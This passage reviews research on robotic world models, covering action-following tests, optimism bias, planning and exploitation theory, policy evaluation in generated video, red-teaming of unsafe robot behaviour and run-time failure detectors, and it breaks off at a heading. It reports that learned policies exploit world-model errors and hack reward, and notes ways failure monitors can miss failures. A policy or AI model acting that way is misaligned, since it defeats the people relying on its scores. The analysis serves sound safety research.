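To test whether a world model follows actions, researchers need to know what each action would really have done. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find this out by running action sequences in the RoboTwin simulator. The world model then predicts a video of each sequence from the same starting images, and another network estimates the positions and angles of the robot's hands in both videos. On the simulator's videos, that network's estimates were off by only 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees on average.

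The test has 1,750 action sequences from 50 tasks. Each is an expert demonstration, expert actions moved to a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions from a learned policy, or arbitrary movements the robot could carry out. The error combines position and angle into one figure in metres. A video in which the arm breaks up or disappears gets a fixed penalty.

Chen and colleagues trained six existing models on expert demonstrations alone. Each model's error was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher on other actions than on demonstrated ones. Some predictions became visually incoherent, while others showed a convincing arm making the wrong movement. When the training data included a wider range of actions, every model's error over the whole test fell, from 0.031 to 0.024 for DreamDojo and from 0.071 to 0.037 for Motus.

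Chen and colleagues also propose a training target that compares two actions, A and B, from the same starting state. The model must correctly predict the difference between the two futures:

‖(*v̂*_A − *v̂*_B) − (*v*_A − *v*_B)‖²

Here *v̂* is the predicted future and *v* the recorded one. In training, the software computes this difference from the outputs of the model's first denoising step. If the model ignores the action, the predicted difference is zero and the loss is large. In a smaller test on ten tasks, this target lowered the error from 0.026 to 0.021. A second target, which makes the network's internal values predict the hands' movement, reduced it to 0.019.

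The finished WorldSync model had an error of 0.0234 on the full test without extra robot pretraining, almost the same as DreamDojo's 0.0237 with the wider data. The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty, because Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the commanded path more accurately than WorldSync, but 11% of its videos failed the visual check, compared with 2% for WorldSync.

These figures cover only the robot's hands. A model could place the hands correctly in every image and still show a cup rising when the robot has failed to grasp it.

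### Spoiled actions that appear to succeed

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) test for false success directly in *MiraBench*. They take a successful action and spoil it in one of six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an approach that goes too far. They then measure how often the predicted video shows the failure, and call the tendency to show success instead "optimism bias".

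The table gives results for some of the 12 model configurations. GR-1 is a humanoid robot whose recordings consist mostly of successes.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| Same model, further trained on GR-1 | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Same model, further trained on GR-1 | 92.0% | 12.8% |
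| Wan 2.1 | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0% | 35.9% |

Further training on successful recordings made both DreamDojo models much better at predicting normal tasks. But the smaller model then preserved failures in its predictions half as often as before, and the larger one preserved them no more often than before. An engineer who tested only normal actions would have chosen the further-trained version of each model.

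Yang and colleagues explain the bias as a conflict between what usually happens in a scene and what the action implies. Suppose success is 20 times as common as failure in similar training scenes, and the model infers from the spoiled action that failure is 5 times as likely relative to success as it would otherwise be. The odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of success, so the model shows a success 80% of the time. Adding more successful recordings increases the model's bias towards success without improving its estimate of how the action changes the odds.

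The models in the last two rows receive instructions in words instead of motor commands. A sentence that describes a failure may be easier to follow than a small change in a list of numbers, so their scores are hard to compare with DreamDojo's. Wan 2.1 also completed only 58% of normal tasks, so it may have preserved some failures only because it couldn't show success. Nearly all the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so only large differences between models are meaningful. The scores come from automatic judges that agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time.

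### Gaps in the training data

According to Hansen and Wang, hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of simulated video from 210 control tasks, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks. Its hallucinations were concentrated in states the data rarely covered. In the game Pong, for example, the ball sometimes teleported back into play after a point.

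To test whether the model used the actions, Hansen and Wang shuffled them between examples. They counted the model as ignoring the action if shuffling raised the prediction error by less than 10%. They also measured how much the model's predictions varied with the starting noise, along with two other signs of instability. Each of these three measures correlated at about 0.80 with the model's real prediction error.

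Correlation alone doesn't show that missing data cause the errors, so a further experiment changed the mix of training data. Long tasks supply many more video frames than short ones. When the training program sampled all tasks equally, average prediction quality rose by 0.88 decibels, though some of this gain may come from the additional training steps.

Hansen and Wang then tested the model on ten tasks absent from its training. At first, its predictions were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last image. After fine-tuning on 50 recordings per task, the predictions were about 3 to 4 decibels better than repeating the last image, if the recordings came from experts, human play or deliberate exploration. The encoder had caused most of the initial error. When they fine-tuned only the part of the model that predicts the future, the predictions remained more than 11 decibels worse than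 repeating the last image.

A poor encoder can be trained on more data for the specific task, or replaced with one trained more broadly. The encoder from Wan 2.1, which was trained on a far larger and more general collection of video, reconstructed the ten new tasks well without fine-tuning.

Better prediction did not always lead to better planning. On a scale from 0 to 1, planning with the original model scored 0.276 on the new tasks. Fine-tuning on random movements greatly improved the predictions, but planning scored only 0.228. A likely reason is that random movement seldom reaches the states in which the task succeeds. Planning scored 0.325 after fine-tuning on recordings from deliberate exploration, and 0.362 after fine-tuning on expert recordings. There were only three test runs per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

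These experiments are good evidence that coverage matters, but "preventable" in the title is too strong for robots in general. The model was small and all the tasks were simulated. Engineers could collect 50 more recordings wherever the model did badly, but collecting such data is much harder when it involves broken glass or a person's hand.

### Realistic video and useful video

A world model can also rank well on one robot's recordings and badly on another's. Khose and colleagues compared five video models on recordings from two robot platforms, GR-1 and AgiBot. Their main score weights errors by severity, and lower is better. Cosmos Predict2 came first on GR-1 with 0.396 and last on AgiBot with 0.699. HunyuanVideo came third on GR-1 with 0.482 and first on AgiBot with 0.596. The models received an image and an instruction instead of motor commands, so the test measures whether objects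 behave correctly, not whether the arm follows an action.

Khose and colleagues suggest that their diagnostics also predict how useful a model will be. They turned Predict2 and its successor, Predict2.5, into policies, which succeeded in 95.45% and 86.70% of LIBERO trials respectively. The models' diagnostic scores on GR-1 put them in the same order, but their scores on AgiBot were almost identical, and two models are too few to establish a general relationship.

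*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates world models by how often a planner completes a task when it uses them to rank a policy's proposals. In one task, a simulated agent moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object. Success had little to do with how attractive the generated images were. It was more closely related to what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, which they measure by comparing predicted images with the real ones.

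Their evidence that visual quality does not ensure success is stronger than their evidence that controllability explains success. The controllability measure also falls when a model follows the action but gets the scene wrong. The highest success rate on the object task, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes text instructions and had no extra training on the agent's actions.

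For robot manipulation, the benefit of adding a video generator depended mainly on the policy. On four simulated tasks, a vision-language model used as the policy succeeded in 44.5% of runs on its own. Adding any of five unadapted video generators left the figure at 44.0% or 44.5%, and the best adapted generator raised it to 46.5%. With 50 runs per task, a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. A diffusion policy succeeded in 24.0% of runs on its own and 44.7% with the same adapted generator.

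### Why search favours errors

A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose ten candidate pushes are equally good, and each predicted score equals the true score plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictions are right on average, but the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5, so the chosen push looks about 1.5 points better than it is. With 100 candidates, the average overestimate rises to about 2.5 points, but the real result is the same.

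Search can still help when the candidates differ in true score. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of ten candidates is about 2.2 points above average in predicted score and 1.1 above average in true score. With 100 candidates, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. The robot does better with the larger search, but the overestimate also grows. This is consistent with *World-in-World*, where success on the hidden-object task rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the number of predictions per run increased from 3 to 11.

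The calculation changes if the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose 90 familiar candidates are equally good and have errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten unfamiliar candidates are each 1 point worse, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest-scoring familiar candidate is overrated by 2.5 points. The highest-scoring unfamiliar candidate is overrated by 4.6, which puts its score 3.6 points above the familiar candidates' true score. The planner will usually choose an unfamiliar action, even though all of them are worse. A wider search may add mostly such candidates, as it did in the earlier experiment where 288 candidates gave worse selections than 72.

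Refining an action by gradient steps has a similar problem. At the best possible action, the gradient of the true score is zero, so any gradient in the predicted score there comes from an error. Following it moves the action away from the best one.

### Exploiting the model and hacking the reward

In model exploitation, a planner or policy raises its predicted success by exploiting errors in the world model rather than by doing the task better. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the scoring rule, so it can happen even when the world model's predictions are perfect. For example, a Push-T evaluator might ignore the block's angle.

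*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *J*(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in the real environment, with later rewards discounted, and let *Ĵ*(π) be the reward it earns in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π)

For example, one policy may succeed 75% of the time in reality and another 60%, while the world model predicts 70% and 80% respectively. An engineer who relies on the model will choose the worse policy. Reward hacking is defined in the same way, except that the definition compares two reward functions in one environment instead of two models of the environment with one reward function.

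The main theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and a set of policies large enough to contain an open subset. This means the set includes at least one policy that gives every action some probability, together with all policies that differ from it slightly in those probabilities. Under these assumptions, the model is exploitable unless all policies in the set earn the same reward, either in reality or in the model, or the model's ranking of the policies matches their ranking by real reward.

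The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the real reward and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rewards always rise and fall together. The paper shows that they must then rank all policies alike, because both are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the smaller set also contains an open subset.

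The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will matter. The pair could differ by only one success in a million runs. The theorem also doesn't cover the continuous positions and camera images that robots work with. A planner that ranks ten proposals from a frozen policy compares a finite set, and for finite sets the paper found no general condition that rules exploitation in or out.

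### The safe horizon

The paper also gives a condition that rules out large mistakes. It calls a model ε-exploitable if reality and the model disagree about two policies and both prefer their choice by more than ε. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of next states, over all states and actions. The model is not ε-exploitable if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is no longer than:

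*H* = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1 (the full reward for one step) and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps. Planning about 10 times further ahead therefore requires a model about 100 times more accurate. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

Engineers can't easily apply this formula to a real robot. Suppose a model predicts one exact position for a block, and the real block always ends up a millimetre away. The predicted and real outcomes never overlap, so δ is 1, the worst possible value, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps, even though a millimetre may make no difference to the task. The bound supports planning over shorter horizons when a model is inaccurate, but it doesn't give a useful horizon for a particular arm.

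Changing which moment the planner scores can also help for reasons unrelated to model errors. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that score the end of a long plan but execute only its beginning, so the robot replans before it reaches the scored moment. Scoring the end of the executed part instead repaired performance on Push-T. But on a deceptive navigation task, the best single score of this kind led to success only 26.5% of the time, while a planner that used intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. A failed plan therefore doesn't by itself show that the world model was wrong.

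### Training a policy on imagined runs

Reinforcement learning inside a world model repeatedly favors actions that score well. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will succeed, the policy learns to use that grip more often. The policy then takes more actions unlike those in the world model's training data, so the model's predictions become less reliable. Some of Ha and Schmidhuber's game controllers had already failed this way in 2018.

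Jiang and colleagues trained a VLA inside a video world model and tried several ways to limit the harm from the world model's errors. The training program generates a group of imagined runs, and a classifier labels each one a success or failure from the predicted images. The program then makes the actions in the above-average runs more likely. Some runs start near critical moments, especially ones where the policy tends to fail, so the world model has fewer steps in which to accumulate errors. The program also ignores everything after the first predicted success, when hallucinations are common.

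The remaining remedy is to collect fresh data. For each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, Jiang and colleagues first trained the world model on 1,500 recordings from the original policy. After the policy had improved in the world model, they recorded 1,000 runs of the new policy in LIBERO's own simulator and used them to update the world model once. They then continued training the policy in the updated model.

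Average success rose from 39.9% to 69.2%. An earlier method that also trains inside a world model reached 46.2% with the same number of recordings. Practising directly in the simulator reached 44.6%, but each update used nearly 1,000 runs, so 2,500 runs allowed only two or three updates. The result shows that imagined practice can make better use of limited data, but not that it beats real practice when there is enough of both.

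In tests on one of the four groups, the full method succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the original policy. Success fell to 78.2% without the starts near critical moments and to 71.0% without the fresh recordings, so updating the model with them accounted for about half the gain. All versions had the same data budget, which suggests that it matters which policy produces the recordings, not just how many there are.

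A real robot arm picked up a banana and placed it on a plate in 28 of 30 trials, up from 14. With a piece of bread, it succeeded in 27 trials, up from 23, which could be chance. The world model had learned from 150 real runs of the original policy for each task. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their method with simply imitating the successful runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a world model.

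Chen and colleagues compared two world models. With each, they generated imagined runs, kept those that passed checks on progress and on agreement with the commanded actions, and used them to improve a policy. On four real tasks with 25 trials each, the original policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials. They succeeded in 61 after training with Guo and colleagues' world model, which had been adapted using only expert demonstrations, and in 78 after training with WorldSync.

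On the pen-collecting task, success fell from 72% to 64% after practice in the expert-only model. The drop is only two trials, so it is weak evidence that imagined practice made the policy worse. The totals are better evidence that practice in a poor model can be of little use. WorldSync also differs in architecture and training targets, so its wider range of training actions may not explain the whole difference between the two models' results.

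Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose the planner subtracts twice each candidate's error size from its score. The best-looking familiar action falls from 2.5 to 0.5, while the unfamiliar one falls from 3.6 to −2.4, so the planner chooses the familiar action. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, MOReL, a stricter algorithm from 2020, ends an imagined run when a transition is too uncertain, and the resulting policy comes with a guarantee on how far it can be from the best one.

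Unlike the planner in the example, a real planner must estimate the size of each error. If the model is confidently wrong about a loose grip, the penalty will be small and the false success will keep its high score. A large penalty also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar actions that would have worked. Hansen and Wang reverse the sign of the penalty when they collect data, so that the simulated robot seeks out situations where the model is unstable. This exploration improves the model, but a physical robot doing the same would deliberately take the actions whose results are hardest to predict.

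## Testing robot policies inside a world model

Engineers also use world models to test a policy before it controls a robot. Real tests are slow because someone has to arrange the objects, watch the arm and record each result. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where 2,500 runs of the OpenVLA policy took 100 hours of human work. Runs generated by a world model need no robot and break nothing, but they are useful only if their results match what would happen on a real robot.

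### From a photograph to a success rate

A Push-T test would start with a real photograph of the table. The policy generates an action chunk from the photograph, and the world model predicts the resulting images. The policy then generates the next chunk from the latest predicted images, and these steps repeat until the task's time limit. A person or a vision-language model labels the predicted video a success if the block covers the target at the end. The predicted success rate is the share of successes over many such runs.

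Testing a policy inside a world model is a closed-loop test, because the policy responds to the images the world model generates. Quevedo and colleagues' test system, WorldGym, works this way. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses WorldGym to test policies trained inside a world model. It limits each run to 40 steps and takes the majority of five answers from a vision-language model.

In a replay test, the world model receives a real first image and the actions that the policy chose in an earlier run on a robot or simulator. Replay is easier than having the policy respond to generated images, because errors in the generated video can't change later actions and the recorded actions contain hints about what happened. For example, if the gripper missed a cup in the earlier run and the policy reached for it again, the recording includes the second reach. A judge who watches the generated video may therefore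 suspect a miss even if the world model didn't predict one. Because someone must run the policy first, replay can check a world model but can't replace the real test of a new policy.

A closed-loop test is harder because, as Scardecchia and Yang point out, two world models can lead the same policy to take different actions. One wrong image can change the rest of the run. If the world model wrongly shows the cup rising with the gripper, the policy will carry on towards the shelf, whereas on the real robot it might have detected the miss and tried again.

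### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers often use two measures to compare predicted success rates with real ones. The Pearson correlation *r* measures how close the points in a graph of predicted against real rates are to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, *y*ᵢ is the predicted one, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. A value of 1 means all the points lie on one rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

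The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much it matters when the world model puts policies in the wrong order:

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *V*ᵢⱼ

*V*ᵢⱼ is the difference between the real success rates of policies *i* and *j* if the world model ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages each policy's largest *V*ᵢⱼ over all *n* policies, so a lower score is better.

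Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the world model predicts 0.5, 0.55 and 0.2. The correlation is high, at 0.0817/0.0953 = 0.86, but the world model ranks the best two policies in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.2, so each has a worst rank violation of 0.2, while the third policy has none. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.13. An engineer who chose the policy with the highest predicted rate would get one that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 80%.

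Both measures can be perfect even when the predicted rates are wrong. If the world model predicted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15, half the real rates, the correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a world model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across policies, the correlation will be about 0.95. If that standard deviation is only 0.05, the same world model will have a correlation of about 0.45. A high correlation across a mix of excellent and useless policies is therefore weak evidence that the model can choose between two similar versions of one policy, a choice engineers often need to make.

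### The Veo study

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind checked its world model against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The researchers tested eight versions of a VLA on five tasks, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scenes differed in object positions, surrounding objects and backdrops. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes, and others were in another language.

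Each generated run was closed-loop, started from real images from the robot's four cameras, and lasted 8 seconds. People then scored it as a success or a failure. The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real rates but were lower. The paper lists contact with small objects as a remaining weakness and shows an example in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

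With 80 real trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so even these real tests can't reliably rank policies that are only a few points apart.

The researchers also tested conditions absent from the policies' training data. An image generator edited the overhead photograph of a scene, for example by adding a toy, and a version of Veo 2 generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The policy then ran in the edited scene. To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could.

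The four changes were a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that the toys would harm performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The predictions largely matched the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, though the predicted rates were again too low.

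This correlation is across kinds of scene change for one policy, not across policies. With only four points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. The study also found a strong correlation between predicted and real rates when it compared five policies under each kind of change, especially for the cloth and the toys. All five policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to tell apart.

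The generated videos also showed why the best policy failed with unfamiliar objects. In a large share of the failures, the arm went for the wrong object, such as a banana when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl. Engineers can use these videos to decide which demonstrations to collect next, even if the predicted success rate is wrong.

### Tests of other world models

Other studies use different tests and different sources for the true results. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, replays actions and compares the generated outcomes with those in a simulator.

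| Study | Type of test | True results from | Policies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Closed loop | Real robot | 18 | 0.88 |
| Tu and colleagues | Replay | Real robot | 6 | 0.983 |
| Li and colleagues | Replay | Simulator | 4 | 0.937 |

The last figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of rates. It covers 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty.

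Yin and colleagues built their 18 policies by training diffusion policies and fine-tuning the VLA π0 on demonstrations that varied in number and quality. They ran each policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in each world model. The 0.88 figure is for the model trained on robot play. Its predictions for several policies also broadly matched the mix of real failures, such as missed grasps and slips. Models trained on human recordings could reproduce only a narrow set of failures.

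The correlation of 0.88 may understate the world model's accuracy. With 20 real trials, a policy that truly succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%, and this noise lowers the correlation even if the predictions are perfect. But the policies had a wide range of success rates, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

HF-WM, the world model of Tu and colleagues, has the highest correlation in the table. The test used six policies from the RoboArena ranking, each with 90 recorded runs on real robots. For each run, HF-WM received the first image and the actions, and GPT-5 judged the generated video. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 points on average. The MMRV was only 0.002, because the single ordering mistake was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

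These figures don't show that HF-WM is a better test environment than Yin and colleagues' model. Replay is an easier test, and the usual 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap. The interval runs from 0.84 to nearly 1 with six policies, and from 0.69 to 0.95 with 18 policies and a correlation of 0.88.

A world model can also predict the average success rate correctly while being wrong about individual runs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 of 90 runs. If the model predicts failure for 10 of the successes and success for 10 of the failures, its predicted success rate is exactly right despite 20 wrong predictions. These errors can't cancel out when the model is used to choose actions, because each choice depends on single predictions. Tu and colleagues also used HF-WM to choose among four action chunks at each step on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. This raised the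 success rate of the VLA π0.5 only from 27.8% to 30.0%, though the proposed chunks may have been too similar for any planner to help much.

The DreamTrue results show how a world model's errors can cancel out. Four VLAs supplied 240 action sequences for three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting. People judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded, and the researchers compared these labels with the simulator's results. DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for a baseline world model. If each of the 24 combinations of policy, task and setting had ten runs, DreamTrue got at least 17 outcomes wrong and the baseline at least 31. Yet DreamTrue's total number of successes was only one too high, because its false successes and false failures nearly balanced.

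The baseline overrated policies mainly where real success was low, by showing failed grasps as completed tasks. To reduce such errors, Li and colleagues trained DreamTrue on altered actions and used a second model to penalise visible defects, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp. In a separate test of 160 altered action sequences, people found defects in how the robot and object interacted in 48% of videos before this training and 6% after it. The score for following the commanded path was already high and hardly changed.

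Ma and colleagues score each generated run separately instead of comparing averages. They assembled complete closed-loop runs from 324,000 generated clips from more than 100 teams' entries in a public competition. Three people compared each run with its real counterpart. A run got 3 points for the right outcome with good video, 2 for the right outcome with flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome with stable video, and 0 if both were bad. They conclude that, for policy testing, following the actions faithfully over a long run matters more than producing realistic images over a short one.

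This scoring shows individual mistakes, but averaging the scores can hide them. An average of 2 could mean that every run had the right outcome but a flawed video, or that two-thirds of the runs were perfect and the rest had the wrong outcome.

### Underrated and overrated policies

The Veo study's predicted success rates were too low, while DreamTrue's baseline overrated weak policies. Quevedo and colleagues found both errors in one world model. They tested OpenVLA, whose runs had supplied part of the world model's training data, on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. They also tested versions of OpenVLA with random noise added to their actions. The true success rates come from the LIBERO simulator.

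| Policy | Tasks | Simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The world model's scores were too low for the familiar policy and too high for the noisy ones. The low scores are likely because a task succeeds only if every stage goes right, so one wrong image can make it fail. The high scores probably come from false successes.

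Quevedo and colleagues' conclusion that the world model preserves the ranking of policies holds among the noisy policies, but not when the noise-free policy is included. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, noise-free OpenVLA succeeds about 66% of the time in the simulator and 42% in the world model. The world model predicts a higher rate for the version with a little noise, so an engineer who relied on these predictions would choose the noisy policy. The noisy policy's predicted rate has a standard error of 15 points, so its lead may be due to chance, but the world model clearly fails to reproduce the gap of more than 55 points between the two policies in the simulator.

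Predicted success rates are hard to correct with a simple adjustment. Adding 24 points to the average prediction would give the right answer for the familiar policy, but for the version with a little noise, it would raise the predicted rate to 74%, even further from the true 9%.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between world-model and real-world results depends on which policies are tested. A world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. When Yin and colleagues trained a policy inside a world model that had learned from demonstrations, the policy exploited such errors. It gained predicted reward from failures that the model had misjudged, and its real success rate fell.

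A high correlation can also come from differences between tasks rather than between policies. Scardecchia and Yang ran three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks in five world models, and calculated correlations both for each policy separately and for all 51 combinations of policy and task. If some tasks are easy for every policy and others are hard, a world model can get a high correlation by predicting which tasks are easy, even if it doesn't distinguish between the policies.

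A good world model can often predict which policy is better when the policies are similar to those in its training data. The evidence that it can predict how often each policy will succeed is weaker, and its predicted success rate for an unfamiliar policy can be much too high or much too low.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

Red teaming means deliberately searching for situations in which a system behaves badly. Doing this with a real robot could injure someone, so the Veo researchers used generated scenes. They generated tabletop scenes, each paired with a request, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro select pairs in which the scene contained a hazard and judging the danger required both the image and the request.

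The request also had to be one the robot could get dangerously wrong. For example, "pick up the bottle" is ambiguous when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. In other scenes, the robot had to hold a knife by its handle or work near a person. The researchers left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject these without running the policy.

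The researchers then ran the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes. In one generated run, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot had to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and did so without removing them, which could have broken the screen. When they recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

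These cases show that a world model can find real dangers before anyone is exposed to them. But the study doesn't report how often predicted dangers failed to occur on the real robot, or how often the world model missed real ones.

*StressDream* (2026) steers the world model's predictions towards harmful outcomes, whereas editing the scene changes where a run starts. Steering is useful when the same action can have several results. For example, a glass near the edge of a table might stay upright or fall. An ordinary run shows only one of these results, and it may take many runs to see the fall. Steering can make the fall appear sooner.

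Steering deliberately increases the share of harmful runs, so that share does not estimate how often harm would occur. Steering can also make the world model predict physically impossible events, such as a glass falling without being touched. A prediction of harm is therefore a reason to examine the situation, preferably by recreating a harmless version of it with a real robot.

### Why a good ranking is not evidence of safety

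Good results in policy ranking might seem to support using world models to show that a policy is safe. The argument would have three premises:

1. The world model ranks policies correctly by their real success rates.
2. A world model can do this only if it correctly predicts what each policy will do, including any harm.
3. In thousands of generated runs, a new policy harms nobody.

The second premise is false, because average success rates hardly depend on rare events. The argument therefore doesn't show that the policy is unlikely to harm anyone on a real robot. The first premise has reasonable support for familiar policies, and engineers can check the third by counting.

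Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of runs and injures someone in 0.1%, while policy B succeeds in 60% and injures someone in 1%. If the world model predicts everything correctly except that it shows every run with an injury as a success, it will predict success rates of 80.1% and 61%. The ranking is right and the rates are almost exact, but the world model shows no injuries for either policy. The policy that succeeds more often may even be the less safe one, for example if it moves faster and so finishes more tasks but hits people more often.

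Running more tests doesn't help if the world model can't show the harm. Let *p* be the share of real runs that end in harm, and *d* the share of those harmful runs that the world model would show as harmful. If it never invents harm, the chance of seeing at least one harmful run among *N* independent generated runs is:

1 − (1 − *dp*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 3,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful event is 95% if the world model shows every such event (*d* = 1). The chance falls to 26% if *d* = 0.1. If *d* = 0, it is zero regardless of the number of runs.

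*d* may well be low for some kinds of harm. Recordings of robots seldom contain accidents, and according to the Veo study, the developers removed unsafe content from the video generator's pretraining data. This may be sensible for a public product, but it could leave the model with fewer examples of accidents. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, world models further trained on mostly successful recordings seldom showed a spoiled action failing.

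Some harm also doesn't appear in the video. Images can show a gripper touching a hand, but not how hard it presses or whether the object it holds is hot. An 8-second run can end before the harm happens, for example with a cup at the edge of a table, where someone could later knock it off.

Researchers could measure *d* directly for some dangers by staging accidents with props on a real robot. They would give the world model the first image and the recorded actions from each accident, then count how often it shows the accident. A replay test suits this because the recorded actions did cause the accidents. The result would apply only to the kinds of accident they had staged, so a low accident count in generated runs would still provide little evidence about dangers that nobody had thought to include.

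## Detecting unreliable predictions and overriding unsafe actions

Tests before deployment can't cover every danger, so a robot also needs checks while it works. A run-time failure detector monitors the policy and raises an alarm when a run seems likely to fail. A safety filter replaces a dangerous action with a fallback action.

### Signs that a run is about to fail

A detector can compare a diffusion policy's successive action chunks to find unreliable predictions, since the policy doesn't output a calibrated confidence. If the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes 8, the last 8 actions of one chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that samples many chunks at each decision and measures how much the distribution of these overlapping actions changes from one decision to the next.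 A large change suggests erratic behaviour. A policy that repeats the same failed grasp may show no such change, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to detect a lack of progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pair of detectors.

A large change in the distribution of sampled action chunks isn't always a bad sign. When the arm faces an obstacle, half the chunks may go left and half right. Once the arm has started to the left, nearly all of them go left, and the arm is still safe.

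*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) instead measures how spread out the samples are at a single moment, using entropy rather than variance. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the software divides this range into eight equal bins. If half the samples are at −1 and half at +1, their variance is 1 and their entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are spread evenly over the whole range, their variance is 1/3 and their entropy is 3 bits. Entropy is therefore higher for a policy with no clear plan than for one with two clear options, whereas variance is lower.

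Their detector, FIPER, combines this entropy with a test for unfamiliar images. Two small networks take the output of the policy's image encoder. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs nearly match on familiar images but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. FIPER adds up the entropy and this difference separately over the most recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

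Requiring both signals avoids alarms in new situations that the policy can handle. But it could miss a policy that responds to unfamiliar images with only one or two stored movements, because the entropy of its actions would probably be low. The cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues tended to respond this way.

### How many failures detectors catch

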